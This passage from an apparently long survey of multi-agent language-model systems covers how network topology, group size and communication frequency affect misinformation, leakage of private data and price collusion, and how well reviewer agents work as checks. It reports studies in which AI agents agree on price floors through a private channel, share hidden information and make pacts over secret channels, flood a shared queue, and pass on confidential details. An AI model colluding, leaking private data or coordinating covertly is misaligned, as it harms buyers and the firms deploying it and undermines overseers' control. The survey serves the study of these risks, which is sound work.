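This dilution works only while most agents are honest. In the complete graph, accuracy on maths fell from 89 per cent with no misleading agents to 44 per cent with five. When the misleading agent argued for social prejudices instead of false facts, the others almost always rejected the prejudices, whatever the topology.

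The 2024 version claims that networks are safer when agents are farther from the attacker, which fits the chain. In the 2025 version, a measure of how close all the agents are to one another barely correlated with accuracy. Distance from the attacker therefore seems to matter more than distance between agents in general.

Chains did worst in a different experiment from the same year. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems of two to five agents. Performance dropped by 23.7 per cent in linear systems, where messages go one way down a chain. It dropped by 10.5 per cent in flat systems, where all the agents talk to one another, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent compares several answers.

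The two results are compatible. NetSafe measured the average accuracy of all the normal agents, and most agents on a chain are far from the false source. Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured the final output, and on a one-way chain an error in the middle affects everything after it because a correct answer has no other route to the end. Their six systems also differed in roles and instructions, so the arrangement of links may not be the only cause of the gap.

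Later work confirms that no topology is safest for every task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often systems carried out harmful tasks. On one set of browser tasks, agents in a complete graph completed fewer than a single agent did. On a set of computer-use tasks, a single agent completed 4.5 per cent, a star 9.1 per cent, a complete graph 13.6 per cent and a chain 15.9 per cent. The chain also did badly on a set of coding tasks, completing 42.5 per cent. The paper suggests that agents in a complete graph can refuse a harmful plan early because they all see the whole task.

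### Up to 100,000 agents on four networks

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study of topology so far. It uses the naming game with groups of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 agents, and the same four models and eleven word pairs as the earlier study of group size. It also replaces live models with their stored choice probabilities.

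In one network, every agent could meet every other agent. In a second, every agent had exactly four neighbours. A third had hubs. With 10,000 agents, its average was 8.6 links per agent, but a few agents had up to 100. In the fourth, agents had nearly equal numbers of links, with an average of 4.8. The three sparse networks were random apart from the number of links each agent had.

Three of the four models agreed fastest in the complete graph, then in the network with hubs, then in the nearly even one, and slowest with four neighbours each. With QwQ-32B, groups with four neighbours per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as complete graphs, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256, at most 1.05 times. A modest number of links therefore gives most of the speed of a complete graph. With Llama, the fourth model, the order was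 reversed or the topology made no clear difference for some word pairs.

Sparse links sometimes changed which option won, too. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he" in a complete graph, "she" won 95 per cent of the time with 1,000 agents and always in larger groups. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of the time with 1,000 agents, 95 per cent with 10,000 and always with 100,000. Adding agents made both results more certain. The winner depended on the pattern of connections in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which every group agreed.

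Some groups also agreed only when each agent kept the same few neighbours. No group of 1,000 or more Llama agents settled on "young" or "old" when every agent was linked to every other, but all groups with four neighbours per agent did, typically within 80 rounds. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every exchange, no group agreed. Agents that keep meeting the same few neighbours can apparently settle on a word locally, and the agreement then spreads.

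### Hubs and stubborn agents

Passaro and colleagues then tested how easily a minority could overturn an established word. In groups of 10,000, they included agents that always used the rival word and looked for the smallest share of these agents that changed the group's word in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median share across models and word pairs.

| Position of the stubborn agents | Network with hubs | Nearly even network |
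|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with hubs, 260 well-placed agents had as much effect as 1,600 randomly chosen ones or 3,490 poorly connected ones. This ranking held in every condition, though the shares of agents needed varied widely. In some cases, a Llama group abandoned its word without any agents committed to a rival word, and in seven others, the word changed only when every agent was committed to the rival.

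Hubs matter because they take part in more exchanges. An agent's share of all exchanges is proportional to its number of links. The published link counts imply that each of the three groups in the middle column had about 16 per cent of the places in exchanges, and each group in the last column had about 13 per cent. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different conditions, but they suggest that the critical mass is better described as a share of the places in exchanges than as a share of the agents.

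If so, a larger network with hubs could be easier to overturn. In this study, the most connected agent in a network of n agents could have up to √n links, which is 100 links with 10,000 agents and 1,000 with a million. The top hubs in the larger network would then take part in a larger share of the exchanges, so a smaller percentage of agents could be enough to overturn the network. But Passaro and colleagues tested stubborn minorities only with 10,000 agents.

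When stubborn agents were placed at random, sparsely linked groups were usually easier to overturn than complete graphs. The next table gives the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a group. The "favoured" word is the one that the model's groups preferred in a complete graph.

| Model | To overturn the favoured word, complete graph | Four neighbours | To overturn the other word, complete graph | Four neighbours |
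|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A stubborn minority can have more influence when each agent has only a few neighbours than in a complete graph, even though the complete graph has the lowest threshold for spread in the infection model. One exposure can be enough to pass on an infection, while an agent in the naming game weighs its last five exchanges. If 10 per cent of the agents in a complete graph are stubborn, every other agent hears the rival word from them in about a tenth of its exchanges. If each agent has four neighbours, an agent with one stubborn neighbour hears the rival word from it in about a quarter of its exchanges. That agent is more likely to switch, and it can then influence its other neighbours.

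Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, also studied agents that weigh messages, and derived how one stubborn agent's influence changes with n. In their model, ψ is the weight an ordinary agent puts on others' opinions rather than on its own starting opinion. The next table uses their formulas to show how much of the group's final average opinion comes from the stubborn agent when ψ is 0.5 and each agent gives equal weight to all its contacts.

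| Position of the stubborn agent | n = 6 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 58% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Anywhere in a complete graph | 31% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Edge of a star | 23% | 1.3% | 0.01% |

In the star, the central agent's influence multiplied by n grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group, so the exponent is about 1. In the complete graph, the product stays at about 2 at any size, so the exponent is close to 0. However, an unusually persuasive agent that always captures a fifth of everyone's attention would keep about 17 per cent of the influence in even the largest complete graph.

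Experiments by Abedini and colleagues with six agents and six current models support the order of the three positions. On average, a stubborn agent turned 65 per cent of initially correct answers into wrong ones at the centre of a star, 33 per cent in a complete graph and 24 per cent at the edge of a star. Their largest experiments used eight agents, so the rest of the table is theory.

### Which features change as a system grows

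The next table compares networks of 100 and 10,000 agents. Density is the share of possible links that exist.

| Feature, from n = 100 to n = 10,000 | Complete graph | Star | Chain | Four random neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | stays at 100% | 2% to 0.02% | 2% to 0.02% | 4% to 0.04% |
| Average distance, in steps | stays at 1 | stays at about 2 | 34 to 3,334 | under 4 to about 8 |
| Most links of any agent | 99 to 9,999 | 99 to 9,999 | stays at 2 | stays at 4 |

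A star and a chain with the same number of agents have the same density, yet λ₁ grows tenfold in the star and hardly changes in the chain. The difference comes from the star's hub. If a firm routes all its messages through one coordinating agent, that hub gains a connection with every agent the firm adds, even if no one decided to enlarge it.

The average distance between agents also grows as a chain gets longer, which limits how far a secret travels. It grows much more slowly when agents have random neighbours, because some of their links are shortcuts between distant parts of the network. In a ring of 100 agents, one extra link between opposite sides cuts the average distance from about 25 steps to 19 but raises λ₁ only from 2 to about 2.24, so the shortcut speeds up a spread more than it helps the spread survive. A ring or chain has shortcuts only if someone adds them, for example by giving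 two distant teams access to the same customer file.

Clusters are groups with many links inside and few to the outside. If a firm grows by adding separate teams of ten, with a complete graph inside each, λ₁ stays at 9 however many teams there are. If one agent in each team also has a link to another team, λ₁ is still below 10, compared with 9,999 for a complete graph of ten thousand agents. A habit can still persist inside a team, and could be harder to notice if few outsiders see the team's messages. Passaro and colleagues built random networks with few clusters, so their results can't show how well this arrangement works for AI agents.

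### The shared board

On a diagram, a shared board looks like a star with the board in the middle. It needs only one connection per agent, but it exposes every agent as fully as a complete graph does.

The board also differs from an agent at the centre of a star because it keeps and shows everything until someone deletes it, while a coordinating agent can withhold a salary, summarise a message or forget it. Suppose agents pick up the habit of copying addresses from one post on the board, at the same rate of 0.05 a day, and each drops the habit at a rate of 1 a day. Even if the agents never influence one another, about 5 per cent will have the habit at any time while the post stays up, or about 5 agents out of 100 and 480 out of 10,000. The harm is therefore proportional to n, and there is no threshold below which the habit dies out. If agents with the habit add posts of their own, the rate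 at which others pick it up rises with their number, and the board behaves more like a complete graph.

One shared board can therefore change a system's topology completely. OpenAI did not intend the agents in its July 2026 hacking test to contact one another, so the planned network had no links and a λ₁ of zero. Once about 1,200 of them shared a board, every pair could communicate, and a complete graph of 1,200 agents has a λ₁ of 1,199. An audit of the planned connections would have missed these links.

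In practice, agents don't have time to read everything on a busy board. If every agent in that incident had read all of the roughly 63,000 messages, together they would have done about 75 million readings. If each agent reads only the 20 newest posts in a round, most agents in a large group miss most posts. A post pinned at the top of the board would still reach everyone.

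## Does more frequent communication raise the risk?

"More frequent communication" can mean at least four things. The firm with five office agents could let them work through more rounds before a task ends, let each agent send more messages per round, let the agents react to one another within a minute rather than a month, or give two of them a new direct channel.

Faster reactions let a larger group of sellers sustain a high price if they can see one another's prices, but can make collusion harder if they have to guess those prices from noisy evidence. Sellers can agree on a price more easily if they can message each other directly, although in one experiment the sellers that could do so did not clearly earn more. Extra rounds and messages add less risk once the secrets have leaked or the agents can't read everything they receive.

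### How fast a cartel has to react

In the textbook market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, n sellers can sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. Suppose they discount future profits at a yearly interest rate r and can change prices once every D years. The discount factor between one price change and the next is e^(−rD), so the condition becomes

e^(−rD) ≥ 1 − 1/n, which rearranges to D ≤ −ln(1 − 1/n)/r.

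The table gives the longest interval at an interest rate of 10 per cent.

| Sellers | Longest time between price changes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 years |
| 5 | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 37 days |
| 1,000 | 3.7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes |

With a hundred sellers, each gets 1 per cent of the monopoly profit. A seller that undercuts the others and keeps the whole market for 37 days earns about ten years' worth of its usual share. At 10 per cent interest, receiving that share forever is also worth about ten years of it today, so the seller gives up as much as it gains. If the others take longer than 37 days to respond, undercutting pays.

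For large n, the limit is close to 1/(rn), so a cartel that reacts twice as fast can have twice as many members. If software changes prices every minute, about five million sellers could satisfy the condition. Impatience is then no obstacle to collusion in any realistic market, but the sellers still have to settle on a price and notice when someone undercuts it.

Faster repricing can also shorten the time sellers need to settle on stable prices. In the experiment with copies of a DeepSeek model, markets with four sellers took an average of 542 rounds to pass the test for stable prices. That would be more than ten years at one round a week, but about nine hours at one round a minute. Markets with five sellers had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and faster repricing would only have brought them to that point sooner. At 10 per cent annual interest, the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiment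 implies a price change about every six months, far less often than most pricing software changes prices.

People also cooperate more when they can react quickly and see exactly what the other person did. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) describes an experiment by Friedman and Oprea with a 60-second prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The median rate of cooperation was as high as 90 per cent when players could change their choice almost continuously, and close to zero when they could choose only once.

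### When price cuts are hard to see

A seller that can change its price every minute gains nothing from its speed if it takes months to find out about a rival's discounts. Suppose the others notice a secret price cut at an average rate of k times a year, so that the chance of noticing it within a short interval D is about kD. Substituting this into the earlier condition for imperfect detection, δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ), gives, for short intervals,

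n ≤ 1 + k/r.

The maximum size of a cartel does not depend on the interval between price changes. If noticing a cut takes six months on average, k is 2, and a cartel can have about 20 members at 10 per cent interest, whether they reprice every week or every minute. If it takes a day on average, the limit is about 3,650. Faster repricing therefore supports a larger cartel only if members also detect cuts faster.

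This calculation assumes that sellers never mistakenly think a rival has cut its price. If they sometimes do, acting more often can make collusion harder. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separated the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between actions, and faster reporting of information, which are equivalent when everyone can see everything. When partners see one another's actions only imperfectly, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but if the rate is already low, shorter periods and faster reporting both make it harder.

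Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found an even stronger result for two firms that sell the same product. Each firm sees the market price, which moves partly by chance, but not how much the other sells. To discourage overselling, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a cutoff. Sometimes they start one because the price fell by chance, even though neither firm oversold.

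An invented example shows why quick reactions make this worse. Suppose overselling lowers the average price by $1, while the daily price varies randomly with a standard deviation of about $5. Suppose the firms can deter overselling only if each day of it raises the probability of a price war by one percentage point. The table shows how often they would start a price war if they reviewed the evidence every 25 days, every day or every hour.

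| Time between reviews | Chance of a price war per review, nobody cheats | Chance per review, one firm cheats | Chance of a needless price war within 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 7.2% | 32.2% | 7% |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 2.6% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 0.32% | 0.36% | 85% |

Over 25 days, most of the random movements cancel out, so a $1 drop is fairly easy to see. Over a single hour, the drop is almost impossible to see, and a cutoff that catches cheating often enough to deter it also triggers many price wars when nobody has cheated. As the time between reviews shrinks towards zero, these price wars wipe out everything the firms could gain from collusion.

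Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why an agreement between firms to judge each other only once every 25 days fails when they can react daily. If prices have been high for the first half of the period, a price war has become unlikely, so a firm can oversell fairly safely. If prices have been low, each firm expects the other to help bring them back up, which makes overselling at the start less costly.

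Very slow reactions also make collusion harder, because a cheater profits for longer before the others respond. Collusion is easiest at some speed in between. An experimenter who compared only hourly and daily repricing could find that faster repricing makes collusion harder, while one who compared only monthly and yearly repricing could find the opposite.

### Which kind of market AI sellers are in

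Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result requires that new information arrive as continuous noise rather than in sudden events, that firms can react quickly, and that the signals they see depend only on total sales, so that nobody can tell who cheated. Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend the result to more than two firms, and to partners who see only the joint outcome of their efforts. Quick reactions to noisy outcomes could therefore also undermine useful cooperation in a team.

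A real cartel got around the problem by tracking each member's sales. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by setting a target price, but this failed because when the price fell, they couldn't tell who had cheated and blamed one another. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, which averaged out short-term noise and showed who had sold more than their share. Those companies had to buy lysine from the ones that had sold less.

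Where AI sellers can see one another's exact prices, there is none of this noise, and faster repricing should help them collude. Agents that negotiate in private are closer to the lysine producers. But they may sometimes get clear evidence, for example if a customer forwards a rival's secret offer. A later paper, *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010), shows that sudden events like this can support punishments that hurt everyone, such as a price war. Continuously arriving noisy information can provide incentives only if the players transfer gains among themselves.

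Bigoni and colleagues tested the theory on 96 students, who played in pairs. Each player chose to produce three or four units and saw only a noisy price. On average, each earned 2 points if both chose three units and nothing if both chose four. If they chose differently, the one producing more earned 4 and the other lost 1. Players had to keep each choice for one, two or three periods, depending on their group. The researchers had picked the numbers so that, in theory, collusion could last only in the two-period group.

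The overall results did not support this. Players chose the lower output 24.7 per cent of the time when they could change it every period, 25.4 per cent when they had to wait two periods and 20.5 per cent when they had to wait three, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But each student played the game seven times with different partners, and the pattern changed with practice. Cooperation started highest in the fastest group and then declined, while it held up in the two-period group. By the last two games, the two-period group cooperated most, though its lead over the fastest group was still not significant. Speed may therefore reduce collusion only after players have had some practice, and a short test with AI agents could miss this effect too.

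### Adding a private channel

Sellers with a private channel can propose a price instead of waiting for the others to guess it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game played by groups of Claude agents. The most detailed account of the game is 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they almost immediately began discussing how to avoid a price war, and they explicitly agreed on a price floor before the third round.

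The researchers then removed the channel. The agents still matched one another's prices to the cent, using the public board where they posted their offers. The news site Infobae also reports the price floors and the matching, but not the number of sellers or rounds.

The price matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the price floors. Competing sellers with the same costs should also end up at the same price, though it would be close to cost. 冷眸 describes the matching as de facto collusion, but neither account reports how high the prices were. The accounts also don't give separate results for three and eight sellers, so the game doesn't show whether a private channel cancels the effect of adding sellers.

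Anthropic's agents may have matched prices without a communication channel because they reason similarly. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, according to 冷眸, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, since the five DeepSeek copies never settled.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison. In each session, five sellers and five buyers, all GPT-4.1 agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per round in ten sessions and none in another ten.

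| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% confidence interval | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% confidence interval | $381 to $521 | $385 to $919 |

Sellers that could send messages planned to coordinate significantly more often, and their asking prices became more alike over time. But the intervals for trade price with and without messages overlap, and average profit was lower with messages. The published averages imply roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, so the sellers seem to have held out for prices that many buyers wouldn't pay. A single message from the CEO with an order to protect profit margins raised the average trade price to $96.26, a much larger change than the sellers' messages made.

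In this auction, the channel increased attempts to collude more clearly than it increased harm to buyers. The buyers were also language models and could refuse to trade, whereas many pricing experiments replace buyers with a fixed demand formula.

### What agents put in secret messages

Agents that use a channel to collude can also share private information through it, because partners often need to know what each other has. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 1,869 messages from 31 games of *Liar's Bar*, a card game in which players can challenge one another's plays. In these games, agents had accepted the offer of a secret channel. The sender revealed its private hand to its partner in 79.6 per cent of the messages, made a pact not to challenge the partner's plays in 73.7 per cent, and named an opponent to eliminate in 73.6 per cent.

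Games had between 13 and 128 messages, with an average of about 60, and every game contained all of these kinds of message. Most of the qualitative change therefore came from having a channel at all, and extra messages mainly repeated or updated what the partners had already shared. These figures apply only to agents that had chosen to use the channel. The researchers also classified messages by searching for word patterns, so some labels are probably wrong.

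### More rounds

Each additional round also adds less leakage if the secrets stay the same. In MAMA, the test in which one agent tries to obtain another's private data, leakage levelled off after the third or fourth round. But a payroll agent that receives new files every week always has something new to leak, so its total leakage could keep rising in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each file leaked only in its first few rounds.

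Collusion may take longer to develop than leakage. In the metal auctions, sellers who could message each other became better at turning high asking prices into profit towards the end, so messaging would have looked less useful to them in a 10-round test and might have looked more useful in a 100-round test. Sellers who couldn't message each other asked for more than the competitive price only in the first ten rounds or so. The researchers had set the opening asks between $95 and $100, so those early high prices are not evidence that the sellers colluded.

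### More messages than anyone can read

The number of agents, n, limits how many messages they can exchange per round. When every agent reads everyone else's messages, each agent's reading grows with n and the group's total reading grows roughly with n², as in the office of fifty. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can hold only a limited number at a time. The table assumes that each agent writes one 200-token message per round and can hold 200,000 tokens at a time.

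| Agents | Tokens each agent reads per round | Tokens the whole group reads per round | Rounds until an agent's space is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 50 | 9,800 | 490,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 199,800 | about 200 million | 1 |

Doubling the number of messages per agent doubles the values in the middle columns and halves those in the last one. Once the space is full, an agent has to skip messages, forget old ones or rely on summaries.

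Skipping messages changes how leakage grows with n. Suppose each agent sends one message a round to all the others and can read at most 20. Going from 10 agents to 20 raises total readings from 90 to 380, an exponent of about 2.1. Going from 100 agents to 200 raises them from 2,000 to 4,000, an exponent of 1. If leaks are proportional to readings, they would rise steeply in experiments with small groups, but that steep rise wouldn't continue in large ones.

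Summaries have a less predictable effect. If one agent summarises the board for everyone, it decides whether all the other agents see a salary or none of them do. The number of improper readings then depends mainly on that agent's judgement, and a single mistake affects more agents as the group grows.

Sending more messages may also add traffic without helping the agents that send them. In another Anthropic experiment that 冷眸 describes, agents competed to get jobs into a queue with limited capacity and had no direct way to coordinate. They wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. If every agent sends ten times as many requests, none improves its chances relative to the others, but the system has to handle ten times the traffic.

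### Limits on message length

A firm could respond by limiting how much its agents may send. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested such limits with small groups of agents, but they measured the accuracy of answers, not leakage or collusion. In one task, the first agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the second knew which entry they needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models each answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent had to send what it could of the table without knowing the question. When the second agent could ask first, both models answered all 100 correctly.

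Asking first takes an extra message, but the table's owner then has to disclose only one entry. If the table were private, more communication could therefore mean less leakage, as long as the other agent asked only for what it needed. An agent that kept asking could still obtain the whole table, one entry at a time.

The limit also did little to prevent disclosure, because a compact code could fit all 64 entries into one message of at most 64 tokens. A table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens. The agent that received this larger table answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, but got all 25 right when the researchers let it reason for longer. Any protection that comes from giving agents too much to read can therefore disappear when a firm gives them more computing time.

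Agents that share conclusions instead of details reveal less, but may leave out what the other agents need. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only its estimate of the chance that they match, both report 50 per cent and neither learns anything. In 60 order checks of this kind, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, while sharing the details gave 60. A firm that limits messages to protect Anna's salary has a harder task, because the figure takes only a few tokens and would fit within almost any limit that still lets its agents work.

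## Can extra agents serve as checks on one another?

A firm could add agents to review its other agents' messages. If the reviewers make independent mistakes, a majority vote removes most of the errors, and a larger panel is safer. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment, nine models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Extra agents are more useful when they have different evidence and the system compares their answers, though groups of agents often fail to share the evidence that matters.

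### Five reviewers and a vote

Suppose the office adds five agents that judge whether a message contains something private. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

A majority of eleven reviewers would be right 92 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99 per cent. These figures follow from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As with the votes for a coalition, adding reviewers makes the result worse if each one is wrong more often than right.

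The reliability of a majority vote depends more on its margin than on the number of advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that with 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time on average, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote splits 8–6. By the same calculation, a 501–499 majority among 1,000 advisers is no more reliable than two advisers who agree.

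A firm can also choose how many objections it takes to block a message. The table assumes that the five reviewers are equally accurate on private and harmless messages.

| Objections needed | Private messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 83% |
| Three | 84% | 16% |
| Five | 17% | 0.2% |

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it used AI classifiers to pick out members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the fewest false identifications, while accepting an identification from either one missed the fewest people.

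Reviewing messages for leaks also creates another way for information to leak, because a reviewer has to read confidential details, such as a salary, to judge whether a message should include them. If five agents review each message, five more agents could pass the salary on.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

Votes carry less information if the reviewers tend to be wrong about the same messages. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of a single vote. The average of m independent votes has a variance of v/m. If every pair among n votes has a correlation of c, the variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The two are equal when

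m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c),

which is the effective number of independent votes.

| Reviewers | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/c. With a correlation of 0.3, the last 900 reviewers add less than a tenth of a vote.

The formula measures lost information, but it doesn't show whether voting helps. Suppose every reviewer is always right about the easy half of the messages and right only 40 per cent of the time about the difficult half. Each is then right 70 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between them is 0.43. A majority of five is right 66 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only 51 per cent, so a single reviewer would be better. If the same correlation arose because all the reviewers copied one answer in 43 per cent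 of cases and judged independently in the rest, a majority of 101 would be right 87 per cent of the time. A firm therefore needs to know whether most of its reviewers get certain messages wrong.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes a related objection to average measures of independence. An extra vote can change the result only when the other votes are nearly tied, so its independence matters only in those cases.

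### How often different models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

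The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel of nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Five models were equivalent to almost two. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

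Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them too. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, in a test with fixed correct answers. A panel's best member is also a demanding standard of comparison, because a firm may not know in advance which model that is.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair, and a panel with the best model from each family had only 1.9 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

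Larger surveys have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, each reviewer may therefore become more reliable, but adding a second may help less.

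In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Giving agents different inputs may help more than using different models. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* used one underlying model for three classifiers but gave each a different input. Their majority vote was 87.7 per cent accurate, better than any of the three alone.

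### Comparing answers or just collecting them

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how a team's organisation affects its errors. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation, giving single agents and teams the same total token budget.

| Organisation | Error factor from logs | Extra turns | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
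| One agent | 1.0 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent: agents work alone | 17.2 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised: all agents debate | 7.8 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised: a coordinator checks the work | 4.4 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid: a coordinator and some direct messages | 5.1 | 515% | 45.2% |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. For failed tasks, Kim, Gu and colleagues give a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the last column imply a factor of 1.18 for independent agents and almost no change for the other three kinds of team.

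The final step in the independent teams joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result is not evidence against majority voting. It shows that having several agents does not by itself make them check one another. Factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average in teams where a coordinator or other agents examined the answers, but rose by 4.6 per cent in independent teams.

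The checks used up part of a fixed budget, so whether they improved results overall depended on the task. Centralised teams did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could examine separate sources, but 50.3 per cent worse on planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before.

Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the number of agents only from one to nine, with two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger model did best with fewer.

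### Four agents with different facts

Agents with different evidence have to share it before it can improve their decision. Anthropic tested this with groups of four Claude agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

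Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. 冷眸 reports about 36 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 17 to 18 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

All the groups had four members, so the experiment doesn't show how the problem changes with group size. Adding agents that have only the shared facts would probably make it worse, because they would add votes for the wrong option but no new evidence. It could help to add agents that have decisive facts of their own, provided the others took those facts into account.

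An agent that believed every lone dissenter would do better in the group decision but worse in another Anthropic experiment. There, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

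### Design measures and what they cost

Fewer links between agents reduced leakage to the attacker in MAMA, though Liu and colleagues tested only four to six agents. Fewer links may not reduce leakage in normal work without an attacker. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) covers 485 office scenarios, run with different numbers and arrangements of agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured how often a private item reached at least one agent that was not in the original two-agent version and had no permission to see it.

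| Arrangement | Agents | Scenarios with such a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 7 | 35.3% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |
| Complete graph | 4 | 45.6% |
| Complete graph | 7 | 44.1% |
| Complete graph | 10 | 44.7% |

The hierarchy had far fewer links than the complete graph but exposed private items more often. This may be because agents in a hierarchy have to pass work through intermediaries, which then see whatever it contains.

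The rate in the complete graph hardly changed as the number of added agents rose from two to eight. If each added agent had received the item independently, the rate would have risen from 45.6 per cent to about 91 per cent. The outcome probably depends mostly on whether the agent that holds the item discloses it at all. But the measure counts a scenario once whether one agent or eight see the item, so total exposure could still have grown.

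Fewer links between agents can also slow a group down, as they often did in the naming game. In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Engelland (2026) attributes the lasting camps in Pavlova and Tanaka's experiment partly to each agent hearing from only a few others.

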